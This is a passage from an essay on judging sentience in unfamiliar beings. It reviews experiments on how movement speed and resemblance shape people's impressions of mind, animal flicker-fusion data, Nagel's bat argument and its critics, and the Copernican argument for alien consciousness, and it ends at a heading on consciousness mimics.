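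Psychologists call the impression that something has a mind "mind perception", whether or not the impression is correct. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) conclude that because other minds are inaccessible, their existence is "a matter of perception". That doesn't follow, because having limited evidence about a mind, like the alien crew with only a radio, doesn't change whether that mind exists. Experiments on mind perception are evidence about observers, and they bear on sentience only by showing how far to trust an observer's impressions.

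### The timescale studies

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested in 1996 that people attribute minds most readily to things that move at about human speed. A plant, for example, turns towards the light too slowly for anyone to see, and Environmental History Now's *Plant Blindness and "Seeing" Vegetal Timescales* (2024) gives this as one reason why people overlook plants. In a time-lapse film, the same plant can look as if it wants the light. *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007) named the effect Dennett suggested and tested for it in four studies.

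In the first study, 240 people, most of them undergraduates, rated a selection from 22 familiar things, including humans, sloths, hummingbirds, vines and rocks. Each person marked one line to show how fast a thing moves and another to show how much it appears to have a mind. On the 115-millimetre line for mind, humans averaged 108, Venus flytraps 32, vines 18 and rocks 6. The further a thing's rated speed was from that of humans, the less mind people gave it, with average correlations between −0.44 and −0.63 in the three samples. The pattern held among animals alone, and also when the researchers left out pets and farm animals. An animal's brain weight did not predict how much mind people gave it. But the researchers had picked the animals, some for being unusually slow or fast, and people have beliefs about turtles and wolves that have nothing to do with speed.

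The second study used things that nobody had opinions about. Sixty-three students watched nine short films, which showed four robots, a rectangle that seemed to follow a circle, and action figures such as a plastic Godzilla. Each film had three versions. The medium version roughly matched the rhythm of human walking, the slow one ran at 7% to 45% of that speed, and the fast one ran at 2.5 to 8 times that speed. The students rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent the figures seemed, and rated them highest at medium speed. Speed accounted for about 15% of the variation in ratings. However, the slow films lasted 88 seconds on average and the fast ones three seconds, and changing the frame rate may also have made the movements look less fluid.

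In the third study, 49 students watched real people walk down a city street at about half the usual pace, at the usual pace, or at one and a half times the usual pace. They rated each walker on competence, intelligence, smartness and having a mind, and gave the highest ratings to those walking at the usual pace. This held when the researchers compared only the first walker each student saw, so the students weren't just ranking the three against one another. But they may have been rating only how bright the walkers looked, since every walker was plainly a person with a mind and dropping the question about having a mind barely changed the result. The slowest walkers scored lowest here, whereas the fastest robots and figures had scored lowest in the second study. Morewedge and colleagues attributed this difference to the particular speeds they had chosen.

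The fourth study matters most because it gave observers the same information about the target in every version. In the earlier studies, changing the speed also changed what the observer could see of the target, or for how long. In this one, ninety-four students each watched a 35-second animation of a purple blob that oozes down a street and eats a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob moved identically in every version, but the cartoon people behind it walked a dog, jogged and smoked at the blob's tempo, at a third of that speed, or at 3.3 times that speed. Only the comparison with those people could therefore make the blob seem to have more of a mind in one version than in another. The students gave the blob the highest ratings when the people moved at its tempo. This is also evidence against the idea that things seem to have minds when they move within some fixed range of speeds.

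But the effect was very small, with the match in tempo accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings. The result, F(1, 91) = 3.85, is borderline by the usual standard of statistical significance. If the background made no difference, a pattern at least this strong would turn up about once in 19 attempts. In a pilot test, 32 other viewers rated apparent speed on a seven-point scale and gave the sped-up people 4.10 and the normal ones 3.91, so they hardly noticed one of the two changes on which the study relied. Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the blob study.

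### Whether speed affects apparent mind or only liking

Jesse Preston, one of the three original researchers, later helped to challenge their interpretation. In *Timescale Halo*, Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) noted that the first studies had asked only about good qualities, such as intelligence. Scheming also requires a mind, so if people who walk at an average speed seem to have more mind, they should seem both more intelligent and more capable of scheming. If viewers merely like them better, they should seem more intelligent but less scheming.

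Ninety-six students watched the original street videos and rated the walkers on eight good and eight bad mental traits, each from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Slow walkers | Average walkers | Fast walkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good traits (e.g. smart, compassionate) | 4.24 | 4.59 | 4.12 |
| Bad traits (e.g. deceptive, jealous) | 4.21 | 3.92 | 4.46 |

We would expect this pattern if the students' ratings reflected how much they liked the walkers. Speed made no difference to how much mind the walkers seemed to have when good and bad traits were taken together. The students had also rated how positively they felt about each walker, and those feelings accounted for 63% of the link between unusual speed and bad traits, but only 22% of the link with good traits. General liking therefore probably doesn't fully explain the ratings. Some look like ordinary inferences about people in a hurry, since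 fast walkers scored 3.02 for patience and slow ones 5.07.

The figures most relevant to sentience come from a smaller pilot with 51 students. They rated slow, average and fast walkers at 5.16, 5.24 and 5.22 for being conscious, and at 5.06, 4.86 and 4.82 for feeling pain. Walking speed hardly affected whether the students thought these strangers had experiences, even if it changed their opinion of them in other ways. This is unsurprising, because everyone knows that pedestrians are conscious. Hernandez and colleagues caution that their explanation may not extend to robots, animals or blobs, and no comparable study has separated how much people like those from how much mind they seem to have.

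*Attributing Mind to Others* (Zhuzha, 2011), an undergraduate thesis at Union College, looked for the effect at ordinary walking speeds. Zhuzha noted that the slow and fast walkers in the original videos moved at about 2 and 8 kilometres an hour, speeds rarely seen on a street, and that they stood out against a crowd. Her own films showed a single person on an empty street at 3.9, 4.7 or 5.7 kilometres an hour. The 64 students in her analysis gave average mind ratings of 5.08, 5.08 and 5.14 for the three speeds.

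Zhuzha also tested whether observers compare a walker with themselves. If people use their own minds as a starting point for imagining others, a brisk walker should see more mind in brisk walkers. She measured each student's natural pace without their knowledge by asking them to drop a questionnaire in a box down the corridor and timing the trip. How closely a student's pace matched the walker's had no detectable relation to the mind ratings or to how similar the student felt to the walker. Students who felt more similar to the walker, or liked the walker more, tended to give higher mind ratings, but both correlations were modest (0.31 and 0.26). When she separated the capacity to think and plan from the capacity to feel, liking was related only to thinking and planning.

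With roughly 20 students for each speed, Zhuzha could easily have missed a small effect. Still, her result fits the blob study better than it may seem to. The blob study found an influence from the people on the screen, not from the viewer's own tempo, and Morewedge and colleagues expected local norms to matter more than any universal human speed. Together, the two studies suggest that a pace looks odd when it is unusual for its surroundings. If so, an observer can get used to a new pace.

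In *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016) showed 1,610 people footage of a real murder or of violent contact in American football. Viewers could judge the act more intentional in slow motion than at normal speed, partly because they felt that the person had more time to think. Telling viewers how much time had really passed weakened the effect but did not remove it, according to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*. On a simple version of the timescale bias, slowing people down should instead make them look less intentional. Perhaps the two effects concern different questions, since viewers of the murder already knew they were watching a person and were judging only what he had meant to do.

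### Faces, groups and resemblance

The evidence that likeness has a wider influence is less contested. Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal (2015) review several studies in which people attributed more human mental states to animals that more closely resembled humans in body and behaviour. People are also more willing to grant moral rights to creatures they think can feel.

Likeness can affect whether a face seems to have a mind, even when the only likeness is a shared group label. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Hackel, Looser and Van Bavel describe showing people series of pictures that changed by degrees from a doll's or statue's face into a human one, and asking how much of a mind each face had. In the first experiment, they sorted participants into arbitrary groups and told them that each face was based on a member of their own group or of the other one. A face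 had to be 63% human to seem to have a mind if it was said to be from the participant's own group, and 67% human if it was said to be from the other group.

The groups were arbitrary, so membership was no evidence of whether a face had a mind behind it. The difference was small, at four percentage points, and nobody in the experiment mistook a living person for a doll. In a second experiment, which used real groups, students at New York University required more humanness in faces from Boston University than in faces from their own, but only if they identified strongly with New York University.

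The bias could also reverse. Among Democrats and Republicans, those who saw the other party as a threat needed less humanness in its members' faces to see a mind there. Hackel and his colleagues had predicted this, arguing that people have good reason to keep track of what an enemy is thinking. So unlikeness doesn't always make a face seem mindless, because the observer's motives matter too.

### How finely different species resolve time

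An observer's pace also depends on its senses. A flashing light looks steady once it flashes fast enough. The rate at which this happens, the critical flicker fusion frequency, is used to measure how finely an animal's vision resolves time. Healy, McNally and colleagues (2013), in *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information*, collected published values for 34 vertebrate species. Some values came from animals trained to respond when a light began to look steady, and others from electrical recordings of the retina.

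| Species | Flashes per second at which light looks steady | Method |
|---|---|---|
| European eel | 14 | behaviour |
| Leatherback turtle | 15 | retina |
| Cat | 55 | retina |
| Human | 60 | behaviour |
| Dog | 80 | behaviour |
| Chicken | 87 | behaviour |
| Pigeon | 100 | retina |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 120 | retina |

Small animals with a fast metabolism that live in bright light tend to have the highest values. Other things being equal, animals that live in dim light have values about 41 flashes per second lower. *The speed of sight*, a study of how thresholds vary between individuals, notes that a low value need not be a defect, because coarser resolution may help an eye gather light in the dark and follow slow objects. A later review, *A flashing light may not be that flashy*, reports a wider range across the animal kingdom, from 0.57 flashes per second in a snail to between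 300 and 500 in a beetle. The beetle's figure comes from its pit organ, and the researchers who measured it said the figure was not accurate. Few measurements of any kind exist for amphibians, arachnids and many aquatic animals.

Flicker measurements cannot establish that a pigeon, or any other bird, experiences the world in slow motion. *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds*, a study of small songbirds, comes with a film of two flies chasing each other, first at normal speed and then slowed down to show how they might appear to a flycatcher. The slowed film is a good way to show people details they would otherwise miss, but it depicts how time feels to the bird only if birds do experience the world in slow motion.

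Suppose two cameras record the same ten-second walk, one at 60 frames per second and the other at 120. Played back at its own rate, each recording lasts ten seconds, though the second is smoother. The second becomes slow motion only if someone plays it at 60 frames per second. People in effect do this when they imagine a bird's finer vision feeding into a mind that runs at human speed. But the bird's brain might process images as fast as its eyes supply them, in which case a chase could seem to last as long for the bird as for us. A retinal recording is even weaker evidence of how long the chase seems to the bird, because it doesn't show what the brain does with the signal.

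There is other evidence that resolution and felt duration are separate. A person's sense of time speeds up and slows down with emotion, attention and the task. According to *A Mechanism of Synaptic Clock Underlying Subjective Time Perception*, neuroscientists now doubt that the brain has a single central clock, and different regions appear to time intervals shorter than a second and intervals longer than a second. No single measurement of the eye could therefore establish how fast time passes for the animal. Healy and colleagues do cite work linking resolution to felt duration in humans, especially when people track fast-moving objects. That is a reason to investigate the link in other species, but showing that it holds in birds would require some measure of their felt duration.

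Temporal resolution affects the evidence an observer can gather. A tail flick lasting a twentieth of a second spans six flashes at the ground squirrel's limit, three at the human limit and less than one at the eel's. As a rough guide, another squirrel might see a distinct signal where an eel would see a blur or nothing. An observer with slow vision might therefore think fast creatures are moving erratically when they are responding to one another. A high-speed camera would correct that mistake, but it would not have helped the students who watched the blob, because they could already see everything it did.

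### How much a first impression is worth

If impressions of mind depend on how closely a thing resembles the observer, they look like weak evidence, whoever the observer is. An impression is evidence that a thing has a mind only if things with minds produce it more often than things without. Human impressions of slow or strange-looking creatures would be a poor guide to whether those creatures have minds, and aliens' impressions of us would be equally poor.

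This argument is limited because likeness is sometimes good evidence. A human who sees a mind in a chimpanzee's face is responding to a resemblance that comes from shared ancestry, and Sober's account explains why such a resemblance can count as evidence. The problem is likenesses that have no known connection to having a mind. Sloths and hummingbirds both have vertebrate brains, and the speed of their movements is no obvious reason to think either is less sentient than a wolf. A group label assigned by an experimenter is irrelevant to sentience.

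As an invented example of how pace can distort judgments about minds, suppose that half of the things an observer meets have minds, and that things at the observer's own pace seem to have minds three times as often as things at another pace, whether or not they do.

| | Observer's own pace | Another pace |
|---|---|---|
| Things with minds that seem to have one | 90% | 30% |
| Things without minds that seem to have one | 30% | 10% |
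| Probability of a mind if the thing seems to have one | 75% | 75% |
| Probability of a mind if it doesn't | 12.5% | 44% |

When something does seem to have a mind, the impression is equally informative whether or not the thing moves at the observer's pace. The bias matters when something doesn't seem to have a mind. At the observer's own pace, the lack of an impression is strong evidence that there is no mind, but at another pace it is hardly evidence at all. Observers who had learned to trust their impressions among their own kind would put the chance that a slow creature has a mind, when it doesn't seem to, at 12.5%, when they should put it at 44%. But the bias in these figures is far larger than any in the blob study. The published evidence justifies discounting the lack of an impression only slightly for a difference in pace alone, and probably more for differences in body and behaviour.

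Morewedge and colleagues suggest that the bias arises because people attribute minds to things when doing so helps predict what those things will do. On their view, a person can neither catch nor escape something much faster, so a fixed rule such as "Run away!" works better than guessing at its plans. Something much slower is easy to avoid whatever it intends. Thinking about goals is more useful with something closer to a person's own speed. This explanation might seem to support first impressions, because if crediting a creature with goals leads to successful predictions, that is some evidence that its behaviour is organised around goals.

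This defence works best for positive impressions of creatures that people deal with regularly, such as dogs. It doesn't support negative impressions, since a vine that is easy to walk around could still have a mind. The need to predict also produces false alarms. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010) gives the example of a car that seems to have a mind of its own when it starts to stall and lurch. Prediction also depends mostly on knowing what a creature wants and believes, which is not the same as knowing that it feels anything. In a survey that Zhuzha describes, people distinguished the two, crediting God with a great deal of thought and planning but almost no capacity for sensation or emotion, and a five-month-old baby with much more feeling than thought.

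The prediction account has some support from the partisans who were quicker to see minds in opponents they feared, though liking and perceived similarity may well contribute too. Which explanation is right makes little difference to judging sentience. People may fail to see a mind in a slow creature because they have no need to predict it, dislike it, or find it unlike themselves. These are all facts about the people, so none of them is a reason to think the creature has no experiences.

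All the observers in these experiments were human, and most of those in the studies of speed were undergraduates, so the claim that every kind of judge favours its own pace is a conjecture. The prediction account makes it plausible, since any creature that has to deal with others would benefit from attending to those it can catch or escape. But Zhuzha's students did not favour walkers who matched their own pace, and nobody knows whether an alien would. Even an unbiased judge could miss us if it lived much more slowly than we do. To an alien that lived a thousand times more slowly, a person's 16 waking hours would seem to last less than a minute, and a ten-minute conversation about half a second.

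Such an alien could record us and slow the film down, as humans speed up films of plants. But the slow-motion experiments give it reason not to trust how the film looks, because changing the playback speed changes the impression, and no speed is the correct one for seeing minds. Some facts stay the same at every speed, such as the order of events, or whether a plant still turns when the light moves to its other side. Any kind of observer could check these facts, and they are better evidence than the sense that something on the screen wants to reach the light.

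## Whether one kind of mind can conceive another's experience

A camera can make up for a difference in pace, and other instruments for a difference in the senses. With enough instruments, an alien could learn how people behave and what happens in their brains when they have headaches, and still have no idea what a headache is like. Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) gives the best-known argument that instruments cannot close some gaps of this kind.

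Nagel's main subject in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* was whether physical science can explain consciousness. In the preface to a book edition published fifty years later, Nagel (2024) called the point about the bat "just a subsidiary step" in his argument.

### The argument about bats

The subsidiary step is an argument in its own right about what one kind of mind can think about another:

1. Bats have experiences.
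2. Most bats perceive their surroundings mainly by sonar. They shriek, and the echoes tell them the distance, size, shape, motion and texture of things.
3. Bat sonar does not work like any human sense, and there is no reason to think that it feels like anything humans can experience or imagine.
4. People can imagine only what they can build out of their own experience.
5. So people cannot imagine what sonar is like for a bat.
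6. People can still use a bat's body and behaviour to ascribe general types of experience to it, such as perceiving what lies ahead in three dimensions, or some version of pain, fear or hunger. This gives them only a schematic idea of the bat's experience.
7. A bat's experiences also have a specific character, which the schematic idea leaves out. So there are facts about bats that humans cannot conceive.

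Nagel defends the fourth step against the objection that imagination is more flexible than this. A person can picture having webbed arms, catching insects in their mouth and hanging upside down in an attic all day, but Nagel replies that this shows only what it would be like for a human to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. Adding to the picture or taking things away doesn't help, because every version still consists of human experiences.

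Colin McGinn restated the argument in Skeptic in 2018, with a bat as the philosopher. The bat, Tim Nigel, can hear only one pitch, so he cannot follow human music. He can learn all about the human brain without having one, but he cannot fully grasp what it is like to hear a melody without having that kind of experience himself. McGinn holds that concepts of experience differ from all other concepts in this respect.

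The argument depends most on the seventh step. A sceptic may wonder why we should believe that a bat's experience has a specific character if nobody can say what that character is.

### The Martians' mistake

Nagel answers the sceptic by reversing the roles. Suppose that Martians, or intelligent bats, try to work out what it is like to be human. Nothing in their own lives resembles seeing or tasting, and the structure of their minds may prevent them from ever forming the right idea. They might ascribe a few general types of state to us, perhaps perception and appetite, if even those. They would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing more precise that it is like to be human. We know this because we know that our own experience is rich and highly specific, though we lack the words to describe much of it. A human thinking about bats is in much the same position, and would make the same mistake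 by concluding that there is nothing precise it is like to be a bat.

This argument is strong because it needs only one counterexample. The Martians rely on the rule that if they cannot conceive a being's experience in any detail, the being has no such experience. The rule leads from a true premise to a false conclusion when applied to humans, so nobody can safely apply it to bats. The argument doesn't need the Copernican principle, roughly the assumption that one's own case is not special, because even an unusual case can refute a general rule. It also counts against saying that the Martians' denial is correct for Martians. A toothache hurts whether or not a Martian can conceive of the pain, and a relativistic theory of consciousness, on which a being's consciousness can depend on the observer, has to account for that.

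We can know that the Martians are wrong and still be unable to prove it to them, because they cannot check the knowledge that refutes them. If a human tells them that toothache has a quite specific feel, they receive only the words. A robot that felt nothing might produce the same words, though Nagel leaves open whether such a robot is possible. To the Martians, human confidence is just one more piece of human behaviour to explain.

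The Martians could discover their mistake without trusting us, though. If they are conscious, each of them knows of experiences that a sufficiently different judge could not conceive, so they can see that their rule would give a false result if such a judge applied it to them. They would learn that their failure to conceive human experience is no evidence against it. To establish that humans have experiences, they would still need ordinary positive evidence from bodies and behaviour.

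### Whether there is experience and what it is like

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* separates two questions that Nagel's bat argument makes easy to confuse. The Distribution Question is whether we can know which animals besides humans are conscious, and the Phenomenological Question is whether we can know what their experiences are like, if they have any. Nagel assumed that bats, as mammals, are conscious, and argued about the second question. He chose bats over wasps because people are less confident that animals further from mammals have any experience.

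The second question has two parts, whether people can form the right idea of another creature's experience and whether they can confirm it. Someone might, by luck, correctly imagine what sonar is like but have no way to confirm it. Nagel says in a footnote that he is not raising the problem of confirmation. He means that people cannot form the idea in the first place, so they have nothing to confirm. McGinn, in *On "What is it like to be a Bat?"*, complains that many readers still take Nagel's essay to be about the problem of other minds.

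Five years later, in *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel (1979) said more about the first question. He thinks we often have strong evidence that an experience is present without knowing what it is like, and that this is true of at least some experiences of every animal not very close to us in structure and behaviour. We can do this because our ordinary concept of experience is general. Each of us learns to think of our own point of view as one among others, and the concept still has some content when we apply it to a point of view we cannot take up.

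Nagel goes further and suggests that the universe may contain minds whose outward signs we could not recognise as behaviour. The very slow alien of the previous section might be one such mind. He compares this with physics, where researchers can define a new particle before they know how to detect it. The comparison shows that the suggestion is coherent, but it gives no reason to believe in any particular hidden mind, just as physicists do not accept a particle merely because they can define it.

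The philosopher Kathleen Akins has questioned Nagel's assumption that a bat has a point of view. As *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness* explains, she asks us to imagine a tiny pilot inside the bat, who flies it by reading dials that show a target's range, its direction and how suitable it is as food. Regions of the bat's auditory cortex supply much the same information as the dials. But a simple control system could do the pilot's job, for instance by triggering a sharp upward turn whenever something large looms ahead. In that case, we need not suppose that the bat represents trees and insects as objects, and Akins tentatively suggests that it may then have no point of view.

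*Strong Neurophilosophy* replies on empirical grounds that bats' sensory abilities are too rich for such short loops between input and output, and that bats are almost certainly conscious. Akins's last step is also doubtful, because a person can feel anxious or smell something burning without perceiving an object in a particular place. A bat that represented no objects might still feel pain and hunger, which is enough for sentience in the narrow sense.

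### How much alike two minds have to be

For Nagel, a point of view is a type that many individuals can share, so one person can know what another's experience is like. But he claims that such an ascription is possible only for someone similar enough to take up the other's point of view, and so to understand the ascription "in the first person as well as in the third". I understand that your tooth hurts partly because mine has hurt. A Martian that had never felt pain might learn from swellings and groans to say "his tooth hurts" at the right moments. It would be right and have good evidence, but it would not understand the ascription in Nagel's sense. A judge who only has to decide whether a being is sentient therefore does not need the kind of understanding that Nagel limits to similar beings.

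The restriction is also a matter of degree. In the same footnote, Nagel admits that crossing the barrier between species may be easier than he supposes. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane. If we knew what that was like, we might be able to imagine roughly what a bat's much finer sonar is like. Nagel adds that even between two people understanding is only partial, and that someone who can roughly take up the bat's point of view will have a rough conception of its experience.

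Schwitzgebel and Gordon argue in *Human Echolocation* that sighted people can already partly conceive of an echolocator's experience. They describe a 1944 experiment in which Michael Supa and colleagues had blind and sighted people walk towards a large board they could not see. The blind participants noticed the board from several feet away and could stop within inches of it. After about thirty trials, the sighted participants did about as well. When the experimenters played noise into their ears, everybody walked into the board every time. In a later study, blindfolded people who made sounds at a target 25 centimetres from their faces could tell circles, squares and triangles apart somewhat better than chance.

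Schwitzgebel and Gordon think there is something it is like for humans to echolocate. Readers can try it by closing their eyes, hissing, and moving a hand towards and away from their mouth. If they are right, the third step of the bat argument is too strong, because bat sonar does resemble something humans can do and probably something they can experience. The resemblance is modest, since guessing the shape of a board is much simpler than catching a moth in flight. The argument would also work just as well with a fish that senses electric fields in place of the bat.

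Their evidence also matters for the Martian example, because it shows that people can misjudge their own senses. One of Supa's blind participants was convinced that he found obstacles through sensations in his forehead and that sounds only distracted him. He changed his mind only after a long series of experiments and several collisions. Schwitzgebel and Gordon conclude that people are often wrong about their experience as well as their abilities. The reply to the Martians still holds even if we describe our experience incorrectly, because it only requires that experience to have some specific character. But we should be less confident in the description we give them.

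### What a judge can learn from outside

Daniel Dennett denied that outside study leaves out anything important about the bat's experience. He proposed a kind of game in which one player describes how things seem to some creature and the other looks for facts that rule the description out. The claim that Winnie-the-Pooh is looking forward to his honey fails because a teddy bear contains only stuffing, and the claim that a bat recognises an eagle by sonar from far off fails because a bat's sonar works only over a few metres. Biologists can settle finer points, for example by testing whether bats can recognise their relatives. If nobody can find a positive reason to reject a description, Dennett would accept it for the time being as an account of what it is like to be that creature. He thought we treat one another in the same way.

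Imagination is an unreliable guide to which things have experiences. It is easy to imagine being Pooh, a teddy bear, and perhaps impossible to imagine being a bat, but only the bat is a serious candidate for having experiences.

Dennett himself raised the objection that nervous systems process a great deal of information unconsciously, so his method might show what a bat can detect without showing whether it experiences anything. He answered that no inner quality is left over once we have explained what a creature can discriminate, what it does with the information and what matters to it. He also denied that consciousness is an all-or-nothing property. Nagel thinks that something is left over, and that we know it from our own case. Experiments on bats will not settle this disagreement, because the two philosophers could accept every result and still disagree about whether the results left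 anything out.

They are closer on what researchers should do next. Nagel ended his essay by proposing an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences, at least in part, in terms that beings incapable of having them could understand. He suggested starting with humans, by looking for concepts that would help explain seeing to a person blind from birth. He thought comparisons such as "red is like the sound of a trumpet" were of little use, but he expected the structure of perception to be easier to convey.

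Suppose, for example, that an alien without colour vision asks people which colour samples look most alike. It would find that small steps lead from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, so the hues form a circle. If it did the same with loudness, it would find a line from quiet to loud. The alien understands circles and lines, so it would have learned something true about how human experience is organised. It would still not know how red looks, because it would have learned only how the colours relate to one another.

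A camera's software can sort colours into the same circle, presumably without experiencing any of them. Such a map therefore describes experience only if the judge has other grounds for thinking there is any. It helps with the Phenomenological Question but not with the Distribution Question. Nagel wanted objective phenomenology to work out the structure of a sense we lack by observing creatures that have it, while still regarding the results as facts about experiences. He also hoped that we could then look at our own experiences in the same detached way. *Strong Neurophilosophy* understates this project by treating it as trivially true and as little more than finding out what information an animal's senses can pick up.

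Even with a complete theory of a cockroach's sense of taste, Nagel says, we would not know exactly how scrambled eggs taste to it. This matters less when deciding whether an animal is suffering, because a judge needs to know that its state is unpleasant, but not exactly how it feels. Unpleasantness is a feature of the general type of experience. But Nagel also thinks that some extraterrestrial experience would probably not fit even our most general terms. A judge faced with such a being might have good evidence that it felt something but be unable to tell whether the feeling was good or bad.

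### Experiences that leave details open

In *Low-Res Consciousness*, an essay that received an honourable mention for the 2025 Berggruen Prize, Yetter-Chappell accepts that we cannot know how alien experiences feel, but argues that we can work out some of the forms they could take. Her main claim is that an experience can be "sparse", meaning that it leaves open details that nothing in the physical world could leave open.

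She counts an experience as sparse only if the detail is missing from the experience itself. A map that uses a few triangles to stand for a mountain range does not count, because the triangles have a definite size and shape even though they don't show how many mountains there are. A blurred letter does not count either, because a printer could reproduce the blur exactly even if we are unsure what the letter is.

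Her first example is human. When she stares straight ahead and attends to a lavender water bottle at the edge of her vision, it looks coloured without looking any particular colour. The eye has far fewer colour-sensitive cells away from the centre, and the brain pools their signals. She argues that when introspection and physiology agree, we should take the experience to be as it seems, rather than insist that the bottle looks a specific shade she cannot identify. That is a reasonable default, though the blind man who trusted his forehead shows that introspection can be wrong.

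She then imagines a philosophical dog. Dogs smell in stereo, so they perceive a smell as coming from a particular place. The dog reasons that all dung has a location and concludes that no creature could smell dung without smelling where it is, though humans do this all the time. A philosophical barn owl, which can locate a sound to within two or three degrees, might likewise find it inconceivable that we hear a baby crying somewhere to our right without hearing exactly where. The dog and the owl make a version of the Martians' mistake, and Yetter-Chappell thinks humans make it too when they declare that nothing could see a tree without seeing where it stands.

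She gets from our own mild cases to such extreme ones by relying on a principle she calls More of the Same. According to this principle, if one experience can leave something open to some degree, nothing in principle prevents another from leaving it open to a greater degree, since any cut-off point would be arbitrary. This is plausible for the direction of a sound, where nothing special happens between 30 degrees and 60, but not for everything that comes in steps. A polygon can have seven sides, or six, or five, but it can't have fewer than three, and that limit isn't arbitrary. So each use of the principle requires checking that no such limit applies.

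Yetter-Chappell makes that check for her most striking example, a triangle that is neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene. The eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley thought a mental image of one was plainly impossible. She concedes that it would be impossible if experiences consisted of separate dots, because the points along a side could not line up with a corner that had no definite position. But some cells in the visual cortex respond to whole edges and curves. If experiences have building blocks of that size too, a creature might experience three straight sides that meet at no definite angles. She suggests more tentatively that some other creature might experience a whole tennis match without any definite order of events, since people who hear two sounds between about 2 and 20 milliseconds apart can tell there were two moments but not which sound came first.

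Yetter-Chappell expects artificial minds, if there are any, to have great potential for sparse experience, because engineers can change how much detail a system stores. A computer can easily record that something is red without recording a shade, but that does not show that it sees anything. She admits that she cannot picture the triangle any better than Berkeley could.

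## The argument that humans are not a special case

A judge may have reason to think that an alien has experiences even without being able to imagine them. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) give an argument that requires no knowledge of the alien's internal workings. They argue that if beings elsewhere plan, talk and cooperate about as well as humans do, humans would have to be extraordinarily lucky to be the only conscious ones, or among the very few. Anyone who meets such a being should therefore presume that it is conscious. This conclusion concerns only sentience in the wide sense.

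### The Copernican principle of consciousness

In cosmology, the Copernican principle is the assumption that we are not in a specially favoured position in the universe. Cosmologists hold it by default and would give it up if observations put us at the centre. Schwitzgebel and Pober propose a counterpart for minds: "Among behaviorally sophisticated entities, we are not specially privileged with respect to consciousness."

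An entity is behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, complex communication and complex cooperation. These terms describe only outward behaviour, as when biologists talk about communication among fungi without supposing that fungi think. An alien species would be behaviourally sophisticated if, for example, its members built devices to extract food, stored what they didn't yet need, avoided dangers well in advance, and used signals with flexible contents to coordinate when far apart. The standard is roughly human ability. Meeting it is enough for an entity to be presumed conscious, but an entity that falls short may still be conscious.

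The principle would be empty if every fact about us counted as special. Any particular sequence of five cards has less than a one in 300 million chance of being dealt, but only some hands need an explanation. A royal flush does, perhaps because it beats every other hand, because it is striking, or because it can be described in a few words. Schwitzgebel and Pober think that consciousness is special in this way and that having ten fingers is not, so the lack of ten-fingered boulders needs no explanation.

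They also consider that aliens might lack consciousness but have some other property that gives their lives just as much meaning. They would then restate the principle to cover consciousness or any such equivalent. This would save the principle, but it would no longer imply that the aliens are sentient.

Even if consciousness isn't rare among sophisticated species, it could be fairly uncommon. If one such species in ten were conscious, we would have been only moderately lucky. To justify presuming that each sophisticated alien species is conscious, Schwitzgebel and Pober add an assumption of symmetry and simplicity. They do not expect the line between conscious and nonconscious species to be arbitrary, so some striking difference should separate the two. Where we know of no such difference, they argue, we should presume consciousness. Evidence that the aliens could not learn flexibly, or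 that they were solid wood inside, would cancel the presumption.

### From alien species to other substrates

Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, use the principle to argue that consciousness can arise in different materials. They call a property substrate flexible to the extent that different materials can realise it. A cup can be glass or ceramic, for example, but not air. Since a chimpanzee's brain differs a little from ours, they think everyone should accept some flexibility for consciousness. They argue for a substantial amount, enough to include beings whose basic chemical building blocks differ from any found on Earth:

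1. Over its whole history, the observable universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species.
2. These species have substantially different substrates.
3. Some of these species with substantially different substrates are conscious.
4. So consciousness is possible in substantially different substrates.

The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, so the first premise requires only one technological civilisation per billion galaxies. Pober and Schwitzgebel cite a survey in which the median scientific estimate was more than one per galaxy. Their figure is therefore at most a billionth of the median, or 0.0000001%. (Their draft mistakenly gives a percentage a hundred times smaller.) Nobody has ever observed a second civilisation, and some astrobiologists think ours may be the only one, so this enormous margin may be less safe than it looks. The survey itself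 comes from a 2021 paper suggesting that intelligent life is rare, "The timing of evolutionary transitions suggests intelligent life is rare".

The second premise draws on chemistry. Life on Earth builds its large molecules on chains of carbon, and attaches mainly oxygen, nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur to give the parts different properties. It makes proteins from a set of twenty amino acids, but the same elements allow about 10⁵⁴ different sets. Ours is close to the best for some purposes, though chemists who searched only part of the range found thousands of others that also do well. Other environments might favour other elements. In sulphuric acid, found in the clouds of Venus, silicon can form many more stable compounds than in water, while most other elements form far fewer. Life there might attach silicon to its carbon chains. Pober and Schwitzgebel cite chemists who say that silicon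 almost certainly could not replace the carbon chains themselves.

A sophisticated creature presumably needs billions of specialised cells or something like them, including some that carry signals between the others and change how they respond over time. Pober and Schwitzgebel see no reason why only our chemistry could supply such cells, though the evolution of intelligence might in principle rule out unusual chemistries.

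For the third premise, Pober and Schwitzgebel judge that we would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if only 2% of sophisticated species were, but less so if 20% were. They therefore suppose that at least 20%, or 200 of the thousand, are conscious. All 200 could still share our chemistry. To argue that this is unlikely, they appeal to symmetry again, since they know of no functional deficit that every other chemistry would bring. They add that, in the same Copernican spirit, we should assume our substrate isn't special either.

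That last assumption is very close to the conclusion. Without it, the argument depends on how common our chemistry is. Suppose that only our chemistry can support consciousness. If 300 of the thousand species share it, then 300 are conscious and humans have not been especially lucky, whereas if only five share it, humans have been very lucky. The huge number of possible amino acid sets suggests that ours is rare, but the fact that ours works so well suggests that evolution might arrive at something similar repeatedly.

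### Consciousness mimics and computer chips

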